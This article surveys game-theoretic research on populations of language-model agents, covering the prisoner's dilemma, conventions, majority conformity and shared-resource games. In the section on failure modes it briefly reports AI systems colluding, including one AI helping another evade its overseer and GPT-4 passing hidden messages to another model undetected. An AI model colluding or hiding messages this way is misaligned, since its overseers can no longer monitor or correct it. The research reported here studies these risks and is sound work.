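# Multi-agent learning and game-theoretic evaluation of generative AI agents

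## Games, learning populations and rules: the background

Multi-agent learning is the study of decision-makers that adapt to one another, whether they are people, firms, animals or programs. A growing share of recent research deals with agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent here is a language model with a goal and the means to act on it, such as by running code, sending messages or placing orders. It has two parts, the model itself and a "harness" of ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, feeds back the results of its actions and keeps its memory (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

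When several agents work in the same market or codebase, the best move for one depends on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Researchers use it to predict how populations of agents will behave, to find rules under which self-interested agents do well together, and to measure how good an agent is when its results depend on its opponents.

### The prisoner's dilemma

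Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, define a game by its players, each player's strategies, and a function that gives every player a number, called the payoff, for every combination of strategies. The payoff measures how good the outcome is for that player, all things considered, so it need not be money.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

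| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses the same numbers and describes cooperating as giving up 1 so that the other player gains 2. Defecting earns 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. It is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. Two players who both follow this reasoning earn 1 each, although they would have earned 2 each by cooperating.

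Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting alone. The game is a social dilemma, meaning that each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. Welfare, the sum of the payoffs, is 4 when both cooperate and 2 when both defect.

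Most games have no dominant strategy. In "Bach or Stravinsky", two friends want to attend the same concert but disagree about which. If both choose Bach, their payoffs are 3 and 2; if both choose Stravinsky, 2 and 3; and if they split up, they get nothing. Attending either concert together is a Nash equilibrium, and the definition gives no reason to expect one over the other. Explaining how players would arrive at either equilibrium requires some account of learning.

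### Three processes called learning

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A developer lets the model act, scores the results, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The change lasts, and every later copy of the model has the adjusted weights.

Adaptation within a conversation does not change the model's weights. The harness places a record of earlier rounds in the text that the model reads, and this changes how the model acts. An agent whose partner defected in round three may defect in round four, but if the record is deleted, the partner's defection no longer affects the agent's choices. Van Duijn and colleagues see the field's emphasis moving from learning during training towards learning while the model is in use.

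Selection changes how common each kind of agent is without requiring any individual agent to change. Users switch from assistants that negotiate badly to ones that negotiate well, and developers retire models that lose customers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats such replacement as a selection pressure alongside training. Selection can therefore make a population much more aggressive in a year even if no individual agent becomes more aggressive.

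Whichever process is at work, each agent's environment includes the other learners, so it changes when they change. Suppose agents A and B have settled on Bach, which A prefers. A's developer then retrains it, and it begins to choose Stravinsky. B still chooses Bach, so its payoff drops from 2 to 0, and its best response is now Stravinsky. But A also earns 0, and if it switches back to Bach just as B switches to Stravinsky, they will again fail to coordinate.

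This is the moving target problem, or non-stationarity. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), most of what researchers know about a single learner no longer holds when two or more learn at once. For example, Hammond and colleagues note that a lone agent using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, is sure to reach an optimal policy under modest conditions. Several Q-learners in a mixed-motive game, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, can cycle endlessly. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma avoids part of the problem because defection is always the best response, even though a defector's payoff depends on whom it plays.

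### Selection in numbers

Replicator dynamics is the usual model of selection. In this model, a strategy's new share of the population is its old share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy's share therefore grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less.

If half the agents in a large population always cooperate, the other half always defect, and they meet at random, a cooperator earns 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so 1 on average. A defector earns 3 half the time and 1 otherwise, so 2 on average. The population average is 1.5, and the cooperators' share falls to 1/2 × 1 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3. At that share, a cooperator averages 2/3, a defector 5/3 and the population 4/3, so the cooperators' next share is 1/3 × 2/3 ÷ 4/3 = 1/6.

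| Step | Cooperators' share | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 7/6 |

After one more step, the share of cooperators is 1/21. It keeps falling because a defector's payoff is always exactly 1 higher than a cooperator's. Defectors' payoffs fall too, because they have fewer cooperators to exploit. Selection therefore favours the agent that does better in each encounter, even though this lowers payoffs across the whole population.

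The speed means little because it depends on the base payoff, which everyone receives before any interaction. The version of the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) includes this payoff, and with a value of 1, the first step goes from 1/2 to 2/5 instead of 1/3. The model also assumes random meetings and has no way to introduce new strategies, so one that has died out cannot return. In the encyclopedia's account, evolution can be cultural as well as biological, with beliefs and norms spreading. Wellman and colleagues recount how researchers found formal links between replicator dynamics and simple reinforcement learning, including Q-learning. The equation is at best a rough guide to the training of a large language model.

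### Choosing the rules

Mechanism design is one remedy when players who pursue their own ends reach a bad outcome. The designer changes the rules of the game and takes the players' motives as they are. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) describes this as adjusting the rules "so that the ensuing equilibria achieve certain goals".

Suppose the prisoner's dilemma has an enforceable rule that whoever defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 2. The lone defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1, and the exploited cooperator's rises from 0 to 2. Cooperating now earns 2 whatever the other player does and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is dominant. Under the replicator rule, these payoffs raise the cooperators' share from 1/2 to 2/3 to 4/5, even though the players are no kinder than before. The difficulty is enforcing the rule, since someone must observe the defection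 and collect the payment.

In classical mechanism design, the designer usually builds the game from scratch, as with an auction. Tewolde and colleagues use "mechanism" slightly differently, to mean an addition to an existing game that leaves players free to act as before and adds no outside payoffs. Repeating the game is one example, since players can then respond to a defection in later rounds.

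Many designers aim for a strategy-proof mechanism, under which no participant can gain by misreporting preferences. One reason to look for truthful rules is the revelation principle, a classical result that whatever a mechanism can achieve with strategic players, some truthful mechanism can achieve too. But a guarantee about equilibrium may not hold for agents that are still learning how to play. Hammond and colleagues cite an analysis by Paes Leme and colleagues (2024) of automated bidders in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and honest bidding is a dominant strategy. The bidding programs adjusted to each other and could fail to settle on bidding their true values.

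### The metagame

A long negotiation between two language models has too many possible moves to write in a table, so researchers treat whole agents as the strategies. In the resulting metagame, each player only chooses which agent to use, and the payoffs are the agents' average results against each other. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) defines metagames as games over complex strategies instead of single actions.

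The payoffs come from simulation. Wellman and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next item is worth to it. They simulated every distinct combination 10,000 times and averaged the profits. When all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5, and a bidder who moves alone to 0.5 gets 44.2, so bidding low is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium in which no bidder randomises, but the margin is small. When all three bid 0.5, each earns 36.8, and a bidder who moves alone to 0.3 gets 36.9, so a small error in the estimates could create a second equilibrium. The 2018 work on metagames limits the effect of such errors. If the estimates are within some margin of the true payoffs, then at an equilibrium of the estimated game no player can gain more than twice that margin by switching strategy.

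The number of combinations to evaluate is a harder limit, because it grows quickly with the number of players. In a symmetric two-player game, six agents make 21 pairings, of which six are self-play (an agent against its own copy) and 15 are cross-play (two different agents). In a symmetric ten-player game, the same six agents make 3,003 combinations. The result also applies only to the agents tested, and a better agent that was left out could overturn it.

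The metagame is appealing for evaluating AI because it matches a choice that people make. Tewolde and colleagues assume that users pick a model according to how well it has performed, and they run replicator dynamics on the result. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) applies the same approach to pricing strategies. A plain average over opponents would reward an agent for exploiting weak rivals that users will soon abandon. Newer rating methods are designed to solve this problem.

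### From programs to language models

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them against each other. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, was particularly effective. By the 1990s researchers were having reinforcement learners play the same game, and from 2017 they had deep neural networks play richer versions of it. Much multi-agent work in those years still dealt with teams that share one goal, or with players whose goals are directly opposed, as in Go.

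In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that cooperative AI deserved to be its own field. They defined it as research that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare, and they named four capabilities it would need: understanding others, communicating, making commitments, and building institutions. In one of their examples, a car has to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and another driver will make room only if the car can commit to moving on rather than staying in the gap. They also warned that the same capabilities can be used to exclude or coerce others.

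A language model can play any game that someone describes to it, whereas Axelrod's entrants and the reinforcement learners were each made for one game. Tewolde and colleagues rely on this flexibility to compare how the same agent behaves under quite different rules, which was hard to do before.

Language models learn from human writing, so they can pick up human biases, such as the tendency to assume that one side's gain in a negotiation must be the other's loss. Because they act through language, they can promise, threaten and explain, and the wording of a scenario can alter their play. A model's statements about a game may not match how it plays. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4, now an old model, played repeated Bach or Stravinsky and chose its own preferred option every round. It could predict the moves of a partner who alternated, but it did not act on the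 prediction. Coordination improved when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

Software is easy to copy and only a few companies build the strongest models, so an agent will often meet a near-copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, if my opponent will almost certainly choose as I do, the only likely outcomes are that we both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each. Some decision theorists conclude that I should cooperate. Others answer that my choice does not cause my copy's choice, and that defecting still yields 1 more whatever the copy chooses. Hammond and colleagues list the first argument as a possible route to cooperation between AI agents. They also warn that near-copies share flaws and can all fail at once.

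### Three ways to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. In one experiment, two models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Without special training, they failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After researchers trained one model to pull over to the right and the other to the left, the pair failed in 31 of 40, although either habit would have worked if both models had shared it.

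Conflict, in this broad sense, arises when agents' goals partly differ and they end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for anyone else. War and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma are both examples. A more everyday example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason to oppose. The textbook case is sellers who together keep prices high. AI systems can also collude, for example when one helps another evade its overseer. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time.

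Conflict and collusion can have the same payoff table. If the two players are rival shops and "cooperate" means keeping prices up, the payoffs are the same as before, but the customers, who are not in the table, are better off when both shops defect. The remedies also differ. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, while greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

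## How agent populations settle on arbitrary conventions

In a pure coordination game, any choice works as long as everyone makes the same one, whereas in Bach or Stravinsky the two friends prefer different concerts. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, and two programs that exchange dates can put either the day or the month first. A convention is a choice of this kind that a whole group shares, often without any authority having picked it.

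When a convention is arbitrary, every shared choice is a Nash equilibrium with the same payoff, so the one agents settle on depends on how they adapt to one another. In some experiments with language models, agents meet in pairs and remember a few past meetings, while in others each agent sees what all the others have chosen.

### The naming game

Researchers have used the naming game since the 1990s to study how conventions spread through pairwise meetings. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with language models, and *Science Advances* published the work in 2025. Their version goes as follows:

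1. A program draws two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent picks a name from a fixed list, usually of single letters, without seeing the other's pick. The program shuffles the list every time.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's record now includes both picks and the payoff. It covers only the last five rounds that the agent played.
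5. The program draws another pair, and so on until one name prevails.

The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a population. Agents get no reward for agreement across the group, and an agent that has just matched on F may next meet one that has settled on J.

In the main experiments, 24 copies of one model chose from a list of ten letters. The models tested were Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. At first, matches were rare and several letters were about equally common, but then one letter became dominant. Every model except Llama 2, which was slower, reached consensus within about 15 population rounds, a unit of time that scales with the number of agents. Llama 3 populations also reached consensus with 200 agents, and with all 26 letters to choose from.

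### Collective bias

Populations can favor one letter even when their individual agents do not, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. In a simpler game with only Q and M, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 populations settled on M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 populations in 36. Single agents with an empty record showed no significant preference. Llama 3.1, for example, picked M 5,079 times out of 10,000. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose populations chose M in 26 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

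Llama 3.1's bias toward M comes from how it responds to failure. After a match, an agent repeats the successful name about 99% of the time, and after a first mismatch it nearly always switches to the name its partner chose. Second-round choices are still close to even, with 49% for M. The bias appears in the third round, among agents that have failed twice. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M chooses M next 85% of the time, while an agent that played Q against M and then M against Q chooses Q only 45% of the time. M gets 56% of all choices in that round, so agents meet it more often, match on it more often and then repeat it.

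The single agents were therefore unbiased only in their first choice. The model's responses to certain histories were already biased, which a test with an empty record could not reveal. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, made use of this by extracting a model's choice probabilities for each of the 1,365 possible records and simulating much larger populations from them.

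The experiments used four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. The word a group came to favour also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences.

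Group size also affected which word won. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference, but "African" won 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group chance effects average out and the group's tendency toward one word determines the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. However, large Llama populations often failed to settle between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

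### Committed minorities

Once every agent remembers only one name, the convention usually persists. To test its stability, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always play the other name. The table gives the smallest number of these agents that overturned a consensus on M, the name the populations favoured, and on Q.

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
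| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 populations abandoned M only when committed agents were the majority. An experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, and thresholds in theoretical models range from 10% to 40%.

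Comparisons between the models are rough. Llama 3 agents remembered three rounds instead of five, and the researchers ran each Llama 3 test only three times. For the other models, the reversal had to happen within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

### Following a visible majority

A public forum or shared workspace lets an agent see many others at once. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied this case in groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. *Science Advances* published a revised version in August 2026. Each agent holds one of two options with meaningless names, "k" and "z". A program picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all the others with their current options, and prompts it to choose which option to support. The agents have no memory, get no reward, and receive no instruction to agree.

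The researchers measured the pull of the majority by recording how often a model picks an option at each size of lead. Let m be the lead of option k, meaning its share of the group minus the share of z. The probability that an agent picks k is then close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the "majority force". At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and at a high β it almost always joins the majority. The curve fitted nine of the ten models, all from the GPT, Claude and Llama families; the exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

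Suppose 100 agents start evenly split, so each is equally likely to pick either option in its first reply. By chance, k gets ahead by 55 to 45, so m = 0.1. For simplicity, assume all the agents choose again at the same time. If β is 3, each picks k with probability ½ [tanh(0.3) + 1], or about 0.65, so on average about 65 agents pick k in the next round. This raises m to about 0.29, and the same calculation then gives about 85 agents. The table compares this with a β of 0.5.

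| Round | Supporters of k, β = 3 | Supporters of k, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55 | 55 |
| 1 | 64.6 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 98.6 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 99.7 | 50.3 |

The dividing line is β = 1. Above it a small lead grows, and below it a small lead fades away.

Unanimity requires a stronger pull. With β = 3, an agent facing a unanimous group still picks the other option about once in 400 replies. That produces an average of 0.25 dissenters among 100 agents, so the group is often unanimous, but 25 among 10,000, so the larger group almost never is. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that unanimity requires a β of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

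Larger groups thus need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakens as the group grows. The critical size is the group size at which the force has fallen to the minimum needed. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the minimum at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks had larger critical sizes. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024.

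Beyond the critical size, the expected time to reach consensus grows exponentially, so in practice groups do not reach it. This is a strict standard of failure, because by the same formula a group of 30 Llama agents, at its critical size, would still have about 96% of its members on one side. The majority disappears only if β drops below 1.

The researchers compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, rightly urges caution about the comparison because people hold groups together through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only read a list of choices. De Marzo himself calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself" in Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*.

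Consensus is harder for larger groups here, although size made the outcome more certain in the naming game. The likely reason is how much the agents read. In the naming game an agent sees at most five past rounds, whatever the group's size, whereas here the list grows with the group. Consensus was harder still in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), where agents with no stake in the result often failed to agree even when none of them was hostile, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts and stalled discussions. De Marzo's agents could hardly fail in this way because a program ran the updates and checked for agreement.

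### Are the models only copying, or recognising the game?

Skill at counting does not explain why some models conform to the majority more than others. De Marzo and colleagues asked models to name the most frequent letter in a sequence. On nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. But when the letters stood for other agents' opinions, GPT-4 Turbo followed the majority strongly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo barely did. The strong conformers may still just be copying the most common letter, since in this experiment that is the same behaviour as following the majority.

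A follow-up that Dolan describes provides better evidence. Models that answered simple visual questions perfectly on their own began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had done so. They conformed more to groups of "scientists" or "judges" than to groups of "kids" or "chatbots", a difference that pure copying would not produce. Wording also mattered in the original experiment. Two of five phrasings gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve, so a measured β describes a model together with a prompt.

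Copying the most common letter cannot fully explain agents' choices in the naming game. Llama 3.1 agents that had failed twice had two Qs and two Ms in their records, so neither letter was more common, yet they chose M 85% or 55% of the time depending on the order of the letters.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise a different objection, that the models may have learned the game from their training data and be reproducing the published result. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many also predicted convergence. Barrie and Törnberg add that after a successful match, the experiment's code removes every other name from an agent's list, which makes further matches trivial.

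Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models misread the situation. When asked whether they faced one player or a population, all of them answered one player. Their advice to lock in the first success would prevent global consensus, because different pairs would lock in different names. A memorised script would also not let a committed minority overturn a settled convention, or make Llama 3.1 abandon Q by itself. The cut-down list helps a pair to agree but does not explain how pairs with different names end up sharing one. The later model by Flint and colleagues has no such step, as records only lose their oldest round, and its populations still converge in nearly every case.

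Training data may well explain why agents repeat choices that worked. It less easily explains which name a population settles on, or why that name differs between models. The influence of training data is the strongest objection when these populations are used as evidence about human societies, because the data describes those societies at length. The origin of the habit matters less for predicting what deployed agents will do.

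### Steering a population

Nobody picks the winning convention in these experiments, but in a large population built on one model, a bias in that model can determine which one wins. The model's developer may therefore have chosen the convention without knowing it. Identical choices by copies of one model also cause other problems, which Anthropic has explored in experiments with groups of Claude agents. It is best to promote a different convention early, while a small lead can still grow, because changing it later requires pushing the group past a tipping point.

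De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extended the visible-majority experiment to meaningful options. They tested nine mostly newer models on 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs. Each model now had a bias towards one side as well as a tendency to follow the majority. If that tendency is strong and the bias weak, a group that starts with a large enough majority for the side it would normally reject can keep that majority. This was possible for about 60% of the pairs with a Gemini model and 30% with a GPT model. The researchers call such a state "misaligned" because it goes against the group's usual preference, whether or not it is harmful.

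A temporary minority can produce such a state. The researchers added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 and later removed them. On some questions, the group kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left, although no agent had any memory of them. In some cases, adding less than 10% of the group's size was enough. On renewable energy, by contrast, the group returned to its earlier view even after 225 stubborn agents had been added and removed.

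Because the agents react to the opinions they see, a few participants who post a great deal could have as much influence as many who post less. A group's size would then be a poor guide to its ability to steer the population. The same tendency to agree would also be undesirable if the agents were competing sellers and the convention were a price. These experiments did not test defences. One possible defence is to record the convention where agents can look it up instead of inferring it from their peers, which would reintroduce the authority that the experiments left out.

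## Agents that share a limited resource

When agents share a budget, a calendar or a fishery, whatever one agent takes is unavailable to the others, whereas agents that only need to agree on a name can all succeed at once. Economists call anything shared in this way a common-pool resource, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin made the overuse of such resources famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons.

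Language-model agents could ruin a shared resource because they are selfish, because they fail to predict what the group will do, or because they follow a habit that does not suit the situation. The remedy depends on the cause, since a fine may restrain a selfish agent but will not help one that fails to predict the group's behavior.

### GovSim and the arithmetic of a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. A run lasts 12 months but ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

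If the stock is S and the group catches H, the stock next month is 2(S − H), so the stock doesn't shrink as long as the group catches no more than half the fish. When the lake is full, that is 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12 instead, the stock drops to 80, then 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month. Each agent has then caught 32 tons, compared with 120 over a year at the sustainable rate.

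A single agent can still gain by overfishing. If it takes 12 tons while the others take 10 each, the lake refills only to 96 tons, and the group has to catch 4 tons less the next month to restore it. If all five share that cut equally, each gives up 0.8 tons. The overfisher ends up 1.2 tons ahead, and the group loses 2 tons overall.

Each model played 15 runs across the three versions. GPT-4o preserved the resource for the full year in 53% of them, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen 110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The other models typically exhausted it within two months. Without the conversations, overuse by the four best models rose by 22%. Agents had mostly used these conversations to agree on a limit at or below the sustainable catch.

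Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures to poor foresight. Models that chose a catch alone picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. The researchers also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", which extended survival by four months on average. The prompt stated that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, so agents no longer had to work out the sustainable catch. The improvement is therefore at least as good evidence that the agents calculated poorly as that they lacked moral reasoning.

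Newer models do better when the lake is stable. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) ran GovSim with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and 72.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds. The comparison with 2024 is rough because these agents also needed seven tons each per round to stay in the game. Nobody starved in only 52.5% of runs. When the lake's capacity gradually shrank to 65 tons, only 20% of runs lasted all 12 rounds, and only 5% did so without starvation. The early surplus, if saved, would have been just enough to feed everyone.

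Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, found a similar weakness in small GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Four copies of a model drew on a shared energy reserve, could not communicate, and had instructions to keep their own power on. They preserved the reserve when it could replenish itself fast enough to meet demand and overdrew it otherwise. Selfishness alone does not explain the overdrawing, because the researchers calculated that self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The agents behaved as if they valued the future much less.

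### Reasoning models and public goods

In a public goods game, agents contribute to a common pool instead of taking from it. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play in groups of four, where each player either contributed its whole endowment or kept it. The game doubled the contributions and split them equally among the four players, so each player got back only half of every unit it contributed. Keeping the endowment was therefore the dominant strategy, although all four players would double their endowments if they all contributed.

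The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how many times each contributed in 100 one-shot games.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | With extended thinking: 93 |

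GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break the decision into steps. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%.

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less. This pattern drives out cooperators under replicator dynamics.

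*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) describes a longer game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among that group's members. Average contributions ranged from 13.7 to 18.7 tokens for the ordinary models and from 5.4 to 12.6 for the reasoning models. The lowest contributor, o1-mini, gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time, and its explanations often cited its own payoff.

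Selfish calculation is the most plausible cause here, especially in the one-shot game, where contributing never raises an agent's own payoff. But more reasoning did not always reduce contributions. At its low, medium and high reasoning settings, o3-mini contributed 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens, although the last figure comes from a single run.

The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also less clear today, because newer models in CoopEval defected in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 in a repeated dilemma. These reasoning models responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. Unlike the non-reasoning models, they also cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating is also the selfish choice. Reasoning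 seems to make models follow the payoffs more closely, which lowers cooperation only when the payoffs reward defection.

### Paying regardless of the risk

Models can also contribute when they should not. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied a collective-risk dilemma, a game designed to model climate negotiations. Six players each start with 40 units. The game has ten rounds, and in every round a player pays nothing, 2 units or 4 units towards a joint target of 120. If the group meets the target, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

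If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each is left with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). The two outcomes are equal at p = 1/2. At a risk of 10%, for example, contributing nothing leaves each player with 36 on average, so meeting the target makes the whole group worse off.

In the main experiment, six copies of one model played together at 11 levels of risk, from zero to certainty. The last column shows how far their average payoff fell below the best possible.

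| Model | Units paid at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Every model except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk; Grok contributed far more. Strong risk aversion could explain this, but neither it nor concern for the group can explain why four of the five models contributed when there was no risk, since those contributions helped nobody. Three models could usually identify which choice had the higher payoff at a given risk, yet they barely adapted their contributions to it.

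Telling agents that only their own cash mattered partly helped. Claude and Gemini then paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid a full share at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from low contributions at low risk to a full share at high risk.

An agent with a fixed habit can appear to cooperate reliably until its partners change. Qwen agents usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left their groups just short of the target. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. GPT-4o's generosity in the public goods game may also have been a fixed habit.

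Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection, with agents copying models that earned more. In a population of six, all in one group, selection favoured Qwen because the smallest contributor to a group always keeps the most. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A low contributor still earns more than the rest of its group, but agents in other groups can earn more than it does if their groups reach the target.

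### When every agent makes the same choice

Some resources renew fully each round, and the only difficulty is that too many agents may use them at once. In Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), each agent either requested one unit or stayed out. It scored +1 for requesting when there was room or staying out when there was not, and −1 otherwise. With four agents and two units, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller models in 53.8%. Agents that decided by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

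The coin flip is a good standard for safety but not for self-interested play, because the payoffs favor requesting more than half the time. If all four agents request with the same probability, requesting and staying out have equal expected payoffs when that probability is about 65%, and the system then overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to this equilibrium, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

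Mori and Johnson suggest that agents with the same history and similar reasoning all expect the same turnout and act alike, which makes their expectation wrong. The evidence for this failure to predict others is weak, because the comparison by size did not hold other conditions constant and most of the models are now old. The personalities in the prompts also had a large effect. With three agents and one unit, groups of "optimists" overloaded the system in 89% of rounds and groups of risk-averse agents in 25%. Within these groups, the agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated from round to round, so a constant excess of requests explains the overloads better than synchronised moves.

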